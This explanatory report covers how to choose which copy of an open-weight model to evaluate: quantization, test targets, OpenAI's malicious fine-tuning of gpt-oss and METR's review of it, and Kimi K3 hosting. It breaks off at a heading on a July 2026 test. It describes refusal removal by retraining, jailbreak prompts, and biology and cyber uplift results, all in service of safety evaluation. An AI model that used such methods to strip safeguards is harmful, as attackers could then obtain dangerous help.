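# Which Configuration to Test: Capability and Safety Evaluations of Open-Weight AI Models

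## What is being tested: copies of a model, numerical precision and three possible targets

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. The developer of a closed model keeps those numbers on its own servers and lets the public send requests to the model, so it can test more or less what its customers use. After an open release, many people run their own copies, which can differ because some store the numbers with fewer digits, some run on other software, and some have had further training. An evaluator therefore has to choose which copy to test before reporting what "the model" can do or what it declines to do.

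Emilio Ferrara, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, argues in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (2026) that an evaluation holds only for the build that was tested, and that a developer may test one build and ship another, compressed several times over. He treats this as a problem for policy as well as engineering. It matters more now that open models are more capable. According to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute put the most capable open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities.

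### Weights, release and serving configuration

A model's parameters are also called weights. *Quantization from the ground up* (Rose, 2026) begins with a single weight of 0.5, which turns an input of 2.0 into an output of 1.0 by multiplication. A large language model repeats that multiplication across billions of weights in many layers, adding up the results as it goes. The weights store almost everything the model has learned and account for almost all of its file size. Rose's example, Qwen-3-Coder-Next, has 80 billion weights and takes up 159.4 gigabytes, or about two bytes (16 bits) per weight. At 4 bits per weight it would need roughly 40 gigabytes, which a well-equipped personal computer can hold.

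Developers cannot take back a model's weights once they have published them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the safety document for two open-weight models, acknowledges that determined attackers could fine-tune the models (train them further on a small set of chosen examples) to bypass refusals, and that OpenAI could then neither add protections nor revoke access. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also treats release as irreversible and the safeguards on released models as relatively easy to remove.

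To get an answer from a model's weights, someone has to load them into a program, choose settings and decide what text surrounds the user's words. These choices and the precision of the weights make up the serving configuration. The prompt template is an easily overlooked part of it. NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights* explains that conversational models are trained on text in a fixed format that marks who is speaking, and that each model family has its own format. A program that uses the wrong format runs the model under conditions it wasn't trained for. OpenAI says that using its format correctly is critical to getting the best capabilities out of gpt-oss.

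Settings can matter even more. Users can set the gpt-oss models to reason at low, medium or high effort. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, the larger model answered 50.4 percent of the questions correctly at low effort and 92.5 percent at high effort, with identical weights and no tools. With tools, the high-effort score rose to 97.9 percent. A capability score for that model is therefore of little use without the effort level.

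The last part of the configuration is the set of protections around the model, such as filters on requests and answers or a company's monitoring of accounts for abuse. A closed product includes these protections, but a downloaded copy has only those that its operator installs. OpenAI warns developers that they may have to add their own safeguards to match the ones in its products.

### What rounding does to a weight

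Of all these parts, precision needs the longest explanation. Precision is the number of bits that store each weight, and quantization is the practice of lowering it by rounding weights to a small set of allowed values. The simplest method picks a step, written Δ, and rounds each weight w to the nearest multiple of it:

ŵ = Δ × round(w / Δ)

If a weight is 0.37 and the step is 0.1, dividing gives 3.7, rounding gives 4, and multiplying back gives 0.4. The file needs to store only the small integer 4 for that weight, plus one step shared by a whole group of weights. The restored weight is off by 0.03 every time the model uses it.

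A larger step allows larger rounding errors. *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (Nagel, Amjad and colleagues, 2021) points out that rounding to the nearest multiple can miss by at most half a step. A step of 0.1 therefore limits the error to 0.05. With a step of 0.25, a weight of 0.37 becomes 0.25, an error of 0.12, while with a step of 0.01 it stays at exactly 0.37.

Nobody gets to choose a tiny step for free, because the number of bits limits the number of multiples available. Four bits can label 16 values and eight bits can label 256. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *AWQ*, set the step from the largest weight in a group:

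Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

where N is the number of bits. If the largest weight, ignoring its sign, is −0.8, then 4 bits give a step of 0.8 / 8 = 0.1, which is the step in the example. Eight bits give a step of 0.00625, and 0.37 becomes 0.36875. Each extra bit halves the step. In the standard approximation that Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, applies to compressed language models, the variance of the error is Δ²/12, so each extra bit cuts it to about a quarter.

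The same formula shows why a single unusually large weight can make rounding much less precise for the whole group. If the group includes a weight of −4.0, the 4-bit step rises to 0.5. A weight of 0.37 is then rounded to 0.5, and every weight smaller than 0.25 in size becomes zero. Keeping the old step and clipping the outlier to −0.8 would keep the rounding errors small but create a large clipping error, a trade-off that Nagel and colleagues describe in general terms. Practical formats limit the problem by dividing the weights into small blocks, each with its own step. Kurt describes blocks of 32 in the basic formats of llama.cpp, a free program for running models on ordinary computers, so an outlier there reduces the precision of only 31 other weights.

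Seven abbreviations are common in discussions of compressed models. The first four refer to ways of storing a number, GGUF is a file format, and the last two refer to methods for choosing the rounded values.

- BF16 is a 16-bit floating-point format that keeps the range of ordinary 32-bit numbers and gives up some of their accuracy.
- FP8 is a pair of 8-bit floating-point formats, of which *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (2022) recommends one, E4M3, for weights.
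- INT4 stores each weight as one of 16 integers, usually from −8 to 7, together with a step that a group of weights shares.
- MXFP4 stores weights as 4-bit floating-point numbers in blocks of 32 that share one 8-bit scale, as Rouhani, Zhao and colleagues (2023) set out in *Microscaling Data Formats for Deep Learning*.
- GGUF, the format that llama.cpp reads, packs the weights, at any of many precisions, and the model's metadata into a single file.
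- GPTQ rounds the weights of a finished model one after another and adjusts those still unrounded to make up for each error; it comes from Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*.
- AWQ, the method of Lin and colleagues, rescales the small share of weights that matter most to a model's output, so that rounding harms them less.

Two people can each make a 4-bit copy of the same model and end up with different weights throughout if they use different formats. MXFP4, for example, takes slightly more than 4 bits per weight, because its shared scale adds 8 bits to every 32 weights, bringing the average to 4.25. Its allowed values are also unevenly spaced: before scaling they are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with either sign. In the group whose largest weight is −0.8, the conversion procedure of Rouhani and colleagues gives a scale of 0.125. The weight 0.37 then becomes 3 × 0.125 =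 0.375, which is closer than INT4 came, while −0.8 becomes −0.75, which is less accurate than INT4's exact −0.8.

A compressed model's performance depends on the compression method as well as the number format. Lin and colleagues compressed OPT-6.7B, an older open model, to a nominal 3 bits using two methods and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The 16-bit original scored 10.86, the version compressed by plain rounding scored 23.54, and the version compressed with AWQ scored 11.39.

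Converting a rounded copy back to higher precision does not restore the original weights. When the software library Transformers loads a GGUF file for further training, it expands the weights to 32 bits, according to Hugging Face's *GGUF* documentation. A weight rounded from 0.37 to 0.4 is still 0.4 afterwards.

### Rounding after training and rounding during it

The methods described so far are forms of post-training quantization, in which someone rounds the weights of a finished model. Often this is someone other than the developer, since the process takes little time or hardware. Frantar and colleagues compressed models of about 175 billion weights in roughly four hours on a single data-centre processor, using a small sample of text to guide the rounding. For each layer, their method looks for rounded weights that keep the layer's outputs on that sample as close as possible to the originals.

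Quantization-aware training includes rounding in the training process. *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method. The training program keeps a full-precision master copy of the weights. On each pass it rounds them, computes the model's output from the rounded versions, and measures the error. It then has to work out how to adjust the weights, but a tiny change in a weight usually leaves its rounded value unchanged, so the slope that training relies on is zero almost everywhere. The common remedy, the straight-through estimator, is to ignore the rounding in this step and apply the correction to the master copy. Small corrections accumulate there until a weight rounds to a different value. Over many passes, the weights reach values that work well once rounded.

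In an experiment by Rouhani and colleagues, ResNet-50, an image classifier much smaller than any modern language model, labelled 77.4 percent of test images correctly at 32 bits. Converting it directly to MXFP4 cut that to 42.4 percent. A post-training method that used sample data to correct errors brought it back to 70.0 percent, and a brief period of quantization-aware training reached 74.9 percent. These tests rounded intermediate results as well as weights, which reduces accuracy more than rounding weights alone, and the gaps can be much smaller in a large language model. Song and colleagues report the same ordering in the wider literature, where training with rounding in place often recovers accuracy that post-training methods lose, especially at very low precision.

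For evaluators, the distinction determines which copy counts as the original. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 shipped at about 4 bits, so their low-precision copies are the developers' own products, not degraded versions of 16-bit originals, as it used to be natural to assume. Expanding such a model to 16 bits makes the file larger but does not recover a lost original. Rounding it again, to 3 bits or into a different 4-bit format, creates a new copy that the developer did not release. "Developer precision" therefore has to mean the precision the developer shipped and tested, and an evaluation report has to state that number.

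### "The model cannot" and "the model refuses"

Evaluators make two kinds of claim about dangerous requests. A capability claim is that a model cannot give substantial help with some serious harm, such as building a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. A refusal claim is that a model declines to give such help when asked. OpenAI makes both claims about gpt-oss. It reports that the default model stays below the company's thresholds for "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cyber operations and AI self-improvement, and that it trained the models to refuse a wide range of harmful requests.

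The two claims need different evidence. A claim that a model cannot do something covers every prompt, tool and attempt, so one clear success refutes it. Failures support it only to the extent that testers tried hard to make the model succeed. Evaluators call that effort elicitation, and it can include better prompts, more computing time or extra training. A refusal rate is an average over a set of harmful requests put to one configuration, so a single failure to refuse is consistent with a rate of 95 percent.

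Refusals can also spoil a capability test. A model that declines every question about pathogens will score close to zero on an exam about pathogens, whatever it has learned. Anyone who removes the refusals will find that knowledge intact, which is one reason for testers of open-weight models to measure capability on versions that no longer refuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research in which retraining on harmful examples disabled a model's safeguards, and adds that reliable tests of how well safeguards resist such attacks remain hard to build. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) found little research on safety tooling specific to open-weight models and lists unsolved problems in several areas, including evaluation.

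Compression also affects the two claims differently. Rounding discards information, so a compressed copy should be at most about as capable as its source. Kurt found roughly this for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. Although one 5-bit copy averaged 69.9 on five benchmarks against 69.5 for the 16-bit original, Kurt warns that a gain this small may be noise. The source's score on a capability test is therefore a reasonable first guess at a ceiling for its compressed copies, at least for abilities that nobody has deliberately suppressed. There is no such rule of thumb for refusals. Rounding could weaken a model's trained habit of refusing or leave it unchanged, and the only way to find out is to compare the two copies on the same requests.

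### Three targets

Let C be the set of copies of a model that exist or are within someone's reach. Each copy c consists of a set of weights and a serving configuration, and s(c) is its score on some test. Three different numbers could then be called "the model's" score.

The developer target is the score of the one copy d that the developer released and tested:

Developer = s(d)

The typical target is an average over all copies, in which u(c) is the share of use that goes to copy c and the shares add up to 1:

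Typical = Σ u(c) × s(c)

The worst-case target is an extreme over the copies that an attacker with budget B can obtain, a smaller set written C(B). For a dangerous capability the extreme is the highest score, and for refusals it is the lowest:

Worst case (capability) = max s(c), over c in C(B)

Worst case (refusal) = min s(c), over c in C(B)

The developer target is the easiest to measure and reproduce, because anyone can download the same files. The results apply to other copies only if those copies behave like the developer's.

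The typical target is the closest to what the public encounters, but it depends on each configuration's share of use, which nobody can fully observe because use on private laptops goes unreported. Download counts are a rough substitute. The shares can also differ depending on whether we count users, conversations or words of output, and one company serving millions of customers may outweigh all hobbyists combined.

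The worst-case target suits questions about misuse, where one capable attacker is enough to cause harm. The Singapore Consensus lists testing for worst-case misuse, including deliberate retraining, among its research priorities for open-weight models. A worst-case result means little without a stated budget, since an attacker with unlimited money could train a new model from scratch. The budget should cover computing power, skill and access to data. Even with a stated budget, testers can try only some of the copies in C(B), so the highest capability they find is a lower bound on the true maximum.

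An invented example shows how much the three targets can differ. Suppose a model exists in three copies, and the attacker can run any of them but cannot retrain them. Copy A is the developer's release, at the precision the developer chose. Copy B is a popular compressed version, and copy C is a much smaller one for weak hardware.

| Copy (invented figures) | Dangerous-capability score | Refusal rate | Share of use |
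|---|---|---|---|
| A, the developer's release | 60 | 95% | 20% |
| B, popular compressed version | 55 | 88% | 70% |
| C, heavily compressed version | 40 | 70% | 10% |

The developer target uses copy A's row, with a capability of 60 and a refusal rate of 95 percent. For the typical target, capability is 0.2 × 60 + 0.7 × 55 + 0.1 × 40 = 54.5, and the refusal rate is 0.2 × 95 + 0.7 × 88 + 0.1 × 70 = 87.6 percent. The worst-case target has a capability of 60 and a refusal rate of 70 percent.

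On capability, the developer's figure equals the worst case here, so a tester who looked only at copy A would have missed nothing. On refusals, the same tester would have badly underestimated how often copies in use answer harmful requests. The developer's copy answers 5 in 100, while the average copy in use answers 12.4, about two and a half times as many. Copy C answers 30 in 100, which the average doesn't show because few people use that copy.

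The two worst-case figures come from different copies, 60 from A and 70 percent from C. No copy in the table has both, so an evaluator cannot run every test on a single "worst configuration". The worst case also depends on the attacker's budget. The worst-case capability is 40 if the attacker's computer can run only copy C, but 60 if the attacker rents a server. If the budget also covers retraining, C(B) includes new copies, one of which may combine A's capability with almost no refusals.

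## OpenAI's gpt-oss: tested as shipped at 4 bits, then retrained for misuse

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on August 5, 2025, OpenAI ran benchmarks and refusal tests on the models in the form it meant to publish. It also retrained the larger model to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate how dangerous an attacker could make it once the weights were public.

### What OpenAI shipped

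Both models have a mixture-of-experts design. Each layer contains many blocks of weights, called experts, and a small component called the router selects a few of them for each word or part of a word. gpt-oss-120b has 36 layers with 128 experts each, and the router selects four at a time. The model has 116.8 billion weights but uses only about 5.1 billion at each step. All the weights must stay in memory because the router may select any expert next.

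The experts make up nearly the whole file. OpenAI puts them at more than 90 percent of the weights, and its detailed counts for the larger model give 114.7 billion out of 116.8 billion, or 98 percent. OpenAI stored these in MXFP4, the block format that averages 4.25 bits per weight. It left the remainder at 16 bits, including the router and the attention layers (which relate the words of a text to one another), according to the specifications that SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, compiled. The "4-bit" model is therefore a mixture, and its size follows from the two parts:

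Experts: 114.71 billion × 4.25 bits ÷ 8 = 60.9 gigabytes

Everything else: 2.12 billion × 16 bits ÷ 8 = 4.2 gigabytes

The total is about 65 gigabytes, which matches the file size in the model card. At 16 bits throughout, the model would take up 234 gigabytes and need at least three data-centre processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, but the shipped version fits on one. The smaller model runs in 16 gigabytes, which many home computers have.

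OpenAI applied the rounding during post-training, when it taught the models to reason, use tools and refuse. The expert weights were already at 4 bits when the models learned to refuse, so the question of whether compression from 16 bits damaged refusals does not apply to the released models.

Outside testers did not always account for the 4-bit release. *Is GPT-OSS Good?* (2025), which compares the two gpt-oss models with six other open ones, describes all of them as tested "in unquantised form". For gpt-oss, that can only mean the 4-bit weights expanded into a larger format. A 16-bit number can hold every MXFP4 value exactly, so the expanded copy should score about the same as the shipped one. The label is still misleading because it suggests that the tested copy was more faithful than the one OpenAI released.

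### Whether the published scores describe the 4-bit model

OpenAI writes on the download page, *gpt-oss-120b*, that all evals "were performed with the same MXFP4 quantization." The model card does not give a precision for its scores. OpenAI writes there only that the results describe the models' "default performance" unless otherwise noted.

OpenAI seems to have added that sentence after the release. *Update README* (Cherrytest, 2025) copied the change into a mirror of the page on August 13, eight days after the models came out. The earlier wording described the models as trained with "native MXFP4 precision" and did not mention the evaluations. Read literally, "all evals" covers the refusal tests as well as the benchmarks. That would mean OpenAI tested the developer configuration at the precision it shipped, although the safety document alone does not show this.

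At high reasoning effort, gpt-oss-120b scored 80.1 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 62.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, which asks a model to fix real software faults. OpenAI's closed o4-mini scored 81.4 and 68.1 percent. The gpt-oss-120b scores apply only if the operator's software passes the effort setting to the model. Willison recorded that in August 2025 one hosted service ran every request at medium effort because its software was outdated. On the 2025 AIME math exam, the model scores 92.5 percent at high effort and 80.0 percent at medium.

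To measure safety, OpenAI reported the share of responses that did not break its content policy. This differs slightly from a refusal rate, because a harmless answer to a harmful request also counts as a pass. On the older, easier test set, gpt-oss-120b passed 96.7 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the category. On a harder set of long conversations, its pass rate ranged from 69.2 percent for advice on non-violent crime to 96.7 percent for sexual content involving minors. Known jailbreaks, prompts written to get around refusals, failed about 98 or 99 percent of the time.

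The model was worse than o4-mini at following its operator's instructions when the user's requests conflicted with them. In one test, the system message, which contains the operator's standing instructions, forbade a phrase, and the user tried to trick the model into producing it. The model avoided the phrase in 78.0 percent of cases, compared with 91.7 percent for o4-mini. OpenAI concluded that developers using the model may be less able to prevent jailbreaks through the system message than OpenAI is with o4-mini.

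### Retraining the model for misuse

An attacker with the weights can try to change any of this behaviour. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that developers of earlier open models had estimated harm by reporting how often the released version refused. They instead use malicious fine-tuning, in which the developer plays the attacker and trains the model further before release. They worked at OpenAI and used its own training system.

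OpenAI assumes an attacker who understands machine learning, can collect specialist data and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but cannot build a model of this level from scratch. That last limit depends more on skill than on money, because the computing to train such a model also costs millions. OpenAI reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million processor-hours, which comes to $4.2 million at an assumed price of two dollars an hour.

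Wallace and colleagues retrained the model with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a grading program rewards the attempts that meet a criterion, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more common. They first rewarded compliance with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its score on general science questions.

The researchers then trained the model in two domains, biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it with a web browser on public and in-house data, including laboratory protocols in which it had to find errors that o3, a stronger closed OpenAI model, had inserted. For cybersecurity, they trained it as an agent with a computer terminal on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver proves a break-in by retrieving a hidden string. They blocked websites that contained solutions. They left out AI self-improvement,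 the third area that OpenAI tracks, because they judged the model to be far from the threshold in that area. They did not retrain gpt-oss-20b.

For comparison, OpenAI used o3 and three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. The conditions were unequal. In the biology tests, OpenAI used a version of o3 trained not to refuse and gave it a browser. The Chinese models had no browser and were not retrained, and OpenAI used jailbreak prompts to get past their refusals.

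### The scores of August 2025

The table gives the main biology results in percent, from a PaperNotes summary of the later conference version, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. The tacit knowledge test has multiple-choice questions about laboratory know-how that is hard to find in print. The long-form questions require written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. In ProtocolQA, the model has to identify what went wrong in a published laboratory protocol. TroubleshootingBench has the same task, but uses protocols that scientists wrote up from their own work and that are not online.

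| Model | Tacit knowledge | Long-form questions | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b before retraining | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| with refusals removed | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| with refusals removed, plus browsing | 75.4 | 66.9 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| with refusals removed, plus browsing and biology training | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 68.7 | 74.4 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
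| Kimi K2 | 74.6 | 66.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 67.8 | 76.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
| o3, refusals removed, with browsing | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| Human expert baseline | 80 | about 20 | 54 | 36.4 |

The first row shows most clearly how refusals can hide a capability. The released model scored zero because it declined to answer the long-form questions. After OpenAI removed the refusals, the model scored 62.5, three times the expert baseline.

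The specialist training added little, raising the four scores by 0.3, 4.6, 2.6 and 1.1 points over the copy that had browsing and no refusals. Browsing accounts for most of the gain on tacit knowledge. OpenAI used extra data to target the model's known weakness on ProtocolQA, but the final copy still scored 11 points below o3 and far below the experts.

Wallace and colleagues write that their retrained model finished one point ahead of o3 on tacit knowledge, but in the figures above it is 1.2 points behind. Either way, the two were about level on that test. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risk, also ran four tests with OpenAI, and the retrained model was roughly equal to o3 overall. It scored 53.6 to o3's 49.0 on knowledge of human pathogens, but 47.9 to o3's 54.8 on questions that only a handful of specialists can answer.

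OpenAI's most heavily trained copy, the one with every addition, scored 36.4 percent on SecureBio's 101 virology questions. The copy with only its refusals removed scored higher, at 42.2 percent, though with so few questions the difference could be chance.

Retraining barely improved the model's performance in cybersecurity. The model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and it did not use its browsing tool in 74 percent of attempts. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and ended three points below o3's. No model, including o3, completed any of the five simulated network attacks unaided. Wallace and colleagues attribute most failures to general weaknesses, such as poor time management and trouble with tools, which more cybersecurity practice would not fix. They did not run the three open-weight rivals on these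 tests.

They also asked what persistence would buy. An attacker can try again after a failure, and they modelled the chance of at least one success in k attempts as

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

where p is the chance of success in a single attempt and α measures how much new ground each retry covers. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If α is lower, the model tends to repeat its mistakes. With an invented p of 10 percent, a 75 percent chance of success takes about 13 attempts when α is 1 but about 173 when α is 0.5. Fitted to the real results, the formula gave 367 attempts to reach 75 percent on the professional challenges. An attacker who searches copied source code for flaws could afford that many. On a live network, so many attempts would probably attract attention.

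OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence and concluded that the retrained model did not reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats.

All these scores are from 2025. OpenAI chose o3 for comparison because it was then among the company's strongest models and still below High. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, released a month before gpt-oss, as High in biology. The results do not show what similar retraining would do to an open model of late 2026, such as Kimi K3.

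### The unknown precision of the retrained copies

Wallace and colleagues do not state the precision at which they trained or tested the malicious versions. The sentence about "all evals" on OpenAI's download page may cover these versions, but it appears in a description of the released models, and OpenAI never published the malicious ones. The researchers also started from a checkpoint saved shortly before training ended, and they warn that their numbers are not exactly comparable with those in the model card.

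The usual public method for retraining gpt-oss is the one recommended in NVIDIA's *Fine-Tuning gpt-oss for Accuracy and Performance with Quantization Aware Training*: expand the weights to 16 bits, train at that precision, and then train briefly with rounding in place to return to 4 bits. NVIDIA, which makes the processors and the software for this, found that skipping the 16-bit stage gave lower accuracy. In its example, retraining raised the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered properly from 30 to 98 percent, which shows how easily ordinary users can change refusals.

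An attacker can stop after the 16-bit stage and avoid any accuracy loss from the second rounding. The 16-bit model needs more than three times the memory, but someone with a seven-figure budget can afford that. If OpenAI tested its malicious versions at 4 bits, it may have missed a slightly more capable copy. If it tested them at 16 bits, its worst-case scores came from a different precision than its default scores. The effect is probably small compared with the 11-point gap to o3 on ProtocolQA, but nobody outside OpenAI can check. A worst-case report should state the precisions at which the testers trained and scored the model.

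### Marginal risk

OpenAI did not base its decision only on how capable the retrained model was. It also asked about marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people can already do with available technology. If W(m) is the worst-case capability score of model m, a simple version for one test is

Marginal risk = W(new model) − max W(j), over the open models j already available

A result below zero means that the release adds nothing on that test. Wallace and colleagues say they gave this comparison more weight than in earlier OpenAI releases because a developer can do little after publishing weights. Withholding a new model does not stop an attacker from downloading an equally capable one that is already on the internet.

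In the table, the retrained gpt-oss led the best open rival by 1.1 points on tacit knowledge, 4.4 on ProtocolQA and 7.3 on TroubleshootingBench, but trailed by 5.3 on the long-form questions. The researchers concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability without substantially advancing the frontier, and said this contributed to the decision to release the model. The abstract of the 2026 ICLR conference version, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, omits the decision and describes the net new harm as limited. Whether the model substantially advanced the frontier is a matter of judgement. Its lead on TroubleshootingBench was statistically significant, even before retraining.

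OpenAI retrained its own model but left the others as they were, so the rivals' scores underestimate W(j). Subtracting them from gpt-oss's score makes its marginal risk look larger than it was, which strengthens OpenAI's conclusion that the added risk was small.

SecureBio's tests give an idea of the size of the error. On the questions for top specialists, the retrained gpt-oss scored 47.9 percent, and DeepSeek R1-0528 scored 26.7 percent without a browser. Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product that the researchers believed to be R1 with browsing, scored 43.1 percent. The lead of gpt-oss was therefore 21 points over R1 without a browser but only 5 over Perplexity's product, and retraining R1 as well might have removed the remaining gap.

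On the other hand, if OpenAI failed to bring out everything gpt-oss could do, then W(new model) was also too low, and the marginal risk was larger than it seemed. The error for the rival models is probably bigger, since OpenAI spent months of expert work on its own model and used only jailbreak prompts on the rivals. But a conclusion about marginal risk doesn't carry over to absolute risk, because bringing out too little of the rivals' capability makes gpt-oss look worse by comparison and open models as a group look safer than they were.

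Marginal risk also depends on when it is measured. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and gpt-oss led by 7 points on tacit knowledge. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out partway through the work, and the lead shrank to about 1 point although gpt-oss had not changed.

On its own, the standard would allow risk to rise to any level through small increases. Suppose each new open model scores three points above the last and every developer calls three points negligible. After ten releases, the best open model scores 30 points higher, though no single release raised the score substantially. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say developers should also consider absolute risk. OpenAI did so through the High threshold, so the definition of that threshold matters.

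### METR's review

Before the release, OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to criticise the method: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR (2025) published its account on October 23. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve the text. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI had it remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper.

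METR saw an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of tests on a maliciously retrained o4-mini. These materials described the method as applied to a closed model, and the experiments on gpt-oss-120b came after the reviewers had commented. OpenAI also limited the review to recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk and better tests or elicitation, and that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not judge the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release it.

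It made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. OpenAI carried out five of those in full:

- It corrected a version of ProtocolQA that had overstated performance, and reran the models on it.
- It added training data closer to the ProtocolQA task.
- It published results showing how scores change with more computing per question.
- It spelled out the attacker's assumed money, skill and data.
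- It separated failures caused by refusals from failures caused by a lack of ability.

None of the six concerned numerical precision. METR's table lists eight of the 17 as implemented, while METR reports OpenAI's own count as nine. OpenAI says it acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations from all three reviewers. It turned down a recommendation to run every test with best-of-N scaffolding, in which the system produces several answers and keeps the best one. OpenAI had tried this in part and expected little further gain.

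The sixth urgent recommendation was for clear criteria for calling a model High, and METR counts it as only partially addressed. OpenAI replied that it decides through a holistic process, and later said that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. Outsiders can therefore check that the retrained model scored below o3 on particular tests, but they cannot check how far below High either model was.

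This matters most for ProtocolQA. By METR's account, it was the only one of four biology evaluations in which o3 had not already passed the expert baseline. Much of the published case that gpt-oss was below High therefore depends on its weakness at finding errors in laboratory procedures, and on how much weight OpenAI gave that weakness, which OpenAI did not explain.

### From "our best attempt failed" to "no attacker can"

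OpenAI's experiment shows what its researchers achieved. It shows the most that any attacker could achieve only if no attacker within the stated budget would do better. OpenAI writes that its cybersecurity results are probably lower bounds on what the model can do, though elsewhere in the same document it says it designed its biology tests to measure "upper-bound capabilities".

The bound was probably fairly tight in mid-2025. Few attackers could match OpenAI's training system, and a novice would have lacked the expertise to assemble some of the data. The model had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, which left less room for further training to improve it. Wallace and colleagues also tried other methods, but taking the model's most common answer over many attempts at a biology question did not help, and no extra technique in cybersecurity added more than four points.

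The researchers also report what they did not try. Their training sets were small and had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Their agents used simple tools, although earlier research had found that teams of agents that divide up tasks can do better. They did not put back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out before training. Restoring those documents might gain little, because with refusals removed from both models, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which had seen more biology data. But the researchers list such retraining among the methods that could still raise capability.

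The budget also excludes some plausible actors. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for legitimate work and then publishes the new weights. An attacker could download them and benefit from an investment far above the assumed limit. OpenAI's threat model omits this case, and METR was not asked to assess it.

How much these gaps matter depends on how far an attacker would have to raise the model's score. On ProtocolQA the final copy was 26 points below the expert baseline, and OpenAI's targeted training had added less than three points. A more skilled attacker in 2025 might have gained several more and still been far below the baseline. On tacit knowledge the difference was about four points, which a modestly better method could have made up. The experiment is therefore good evidence that gpt-oss could not easily become an expert at repairing laboratory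 procedures, but weak evidence of any limit on what it knows.

OpenAI's conclusion also weakens over time, because the weights stay public while methods improve. An attacker in 2026 can use newer training techniques and generate practice data with models much stronger than the o3 that OpenAI used. Each year, the same seven-figure budget also pays for more repeats of OpenAI's retraining.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* covers two models that OpenAI made by further training the gpt-oss pair to classify content under a written policy. OpenAI did not repeat the malicious fine-tuning on them, reasoning that they had received no additional biology or cybersecurity data and so the earlier worst-case estimate still applied. That is sensible, since an attacker with gpt-oss could already have carried out similar training. But the earlier estimate's gaps, including the unstated precision,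 also apply to the new models.

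## Kimi K3: what government testers could run, and checks on hosted copies

OpenAI had the weights of gpt-oss before anyone else and could run or retrain them freely, but government evaluators often have to test whatever copy is available to them. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, before its developer, the Beijing company Moonshot AI, had published the weights, and the hosting setup limited which tests they ran.

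### A 4-bit model that few people can host

Moonshot announced K3 on July 16, 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. Like gpt-oss-120b, K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, but it is about 24 times as large, with 2.8 trillion weights, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*. In nearly every layer, a router picks 16 of 896 experts, so the model uses about 104 billion weights at each step.

Moonshot began rounding the experts' weights to MXFP4 at the supervised fine-tuning stage, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and kept the rounding in place for the rest of training. The attention layers and several smaller parts stay at higher precision. If every weight took MXFP4's 4.25 bits, the file size would be

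2.8 trillion × 4.25 bits ÷ 8 = 1.49 terabytes

and the unrounded parts make the real file somewhat larger. A copy expanded to 16 bits would need 5.6 terabytes and, as with gpt-oss, would be no more faithful. Moonshot advises hosts to use 64 or more data-centre processors. Most people who want to use K3 therefore have to send requests to a company that runs it, unless they compress it much further for their own hardware.

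The gap between announcement and release was deliberate. vLLM (2026), a project that makes free software for serving models, had proposed it so that Moonshot could finalize the weights and settings and vLLM's developers could then test their software against them. Until the release, only partners approved by both Moonshot and the vLLM team could run the prerelease version. Everyone else used Moonshot's apps or its API, the interface through which other programs send requests to a model. A tester with only API access cannot inspect the weights, confirm their precision or retrain them.

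### The joint test of July 2026

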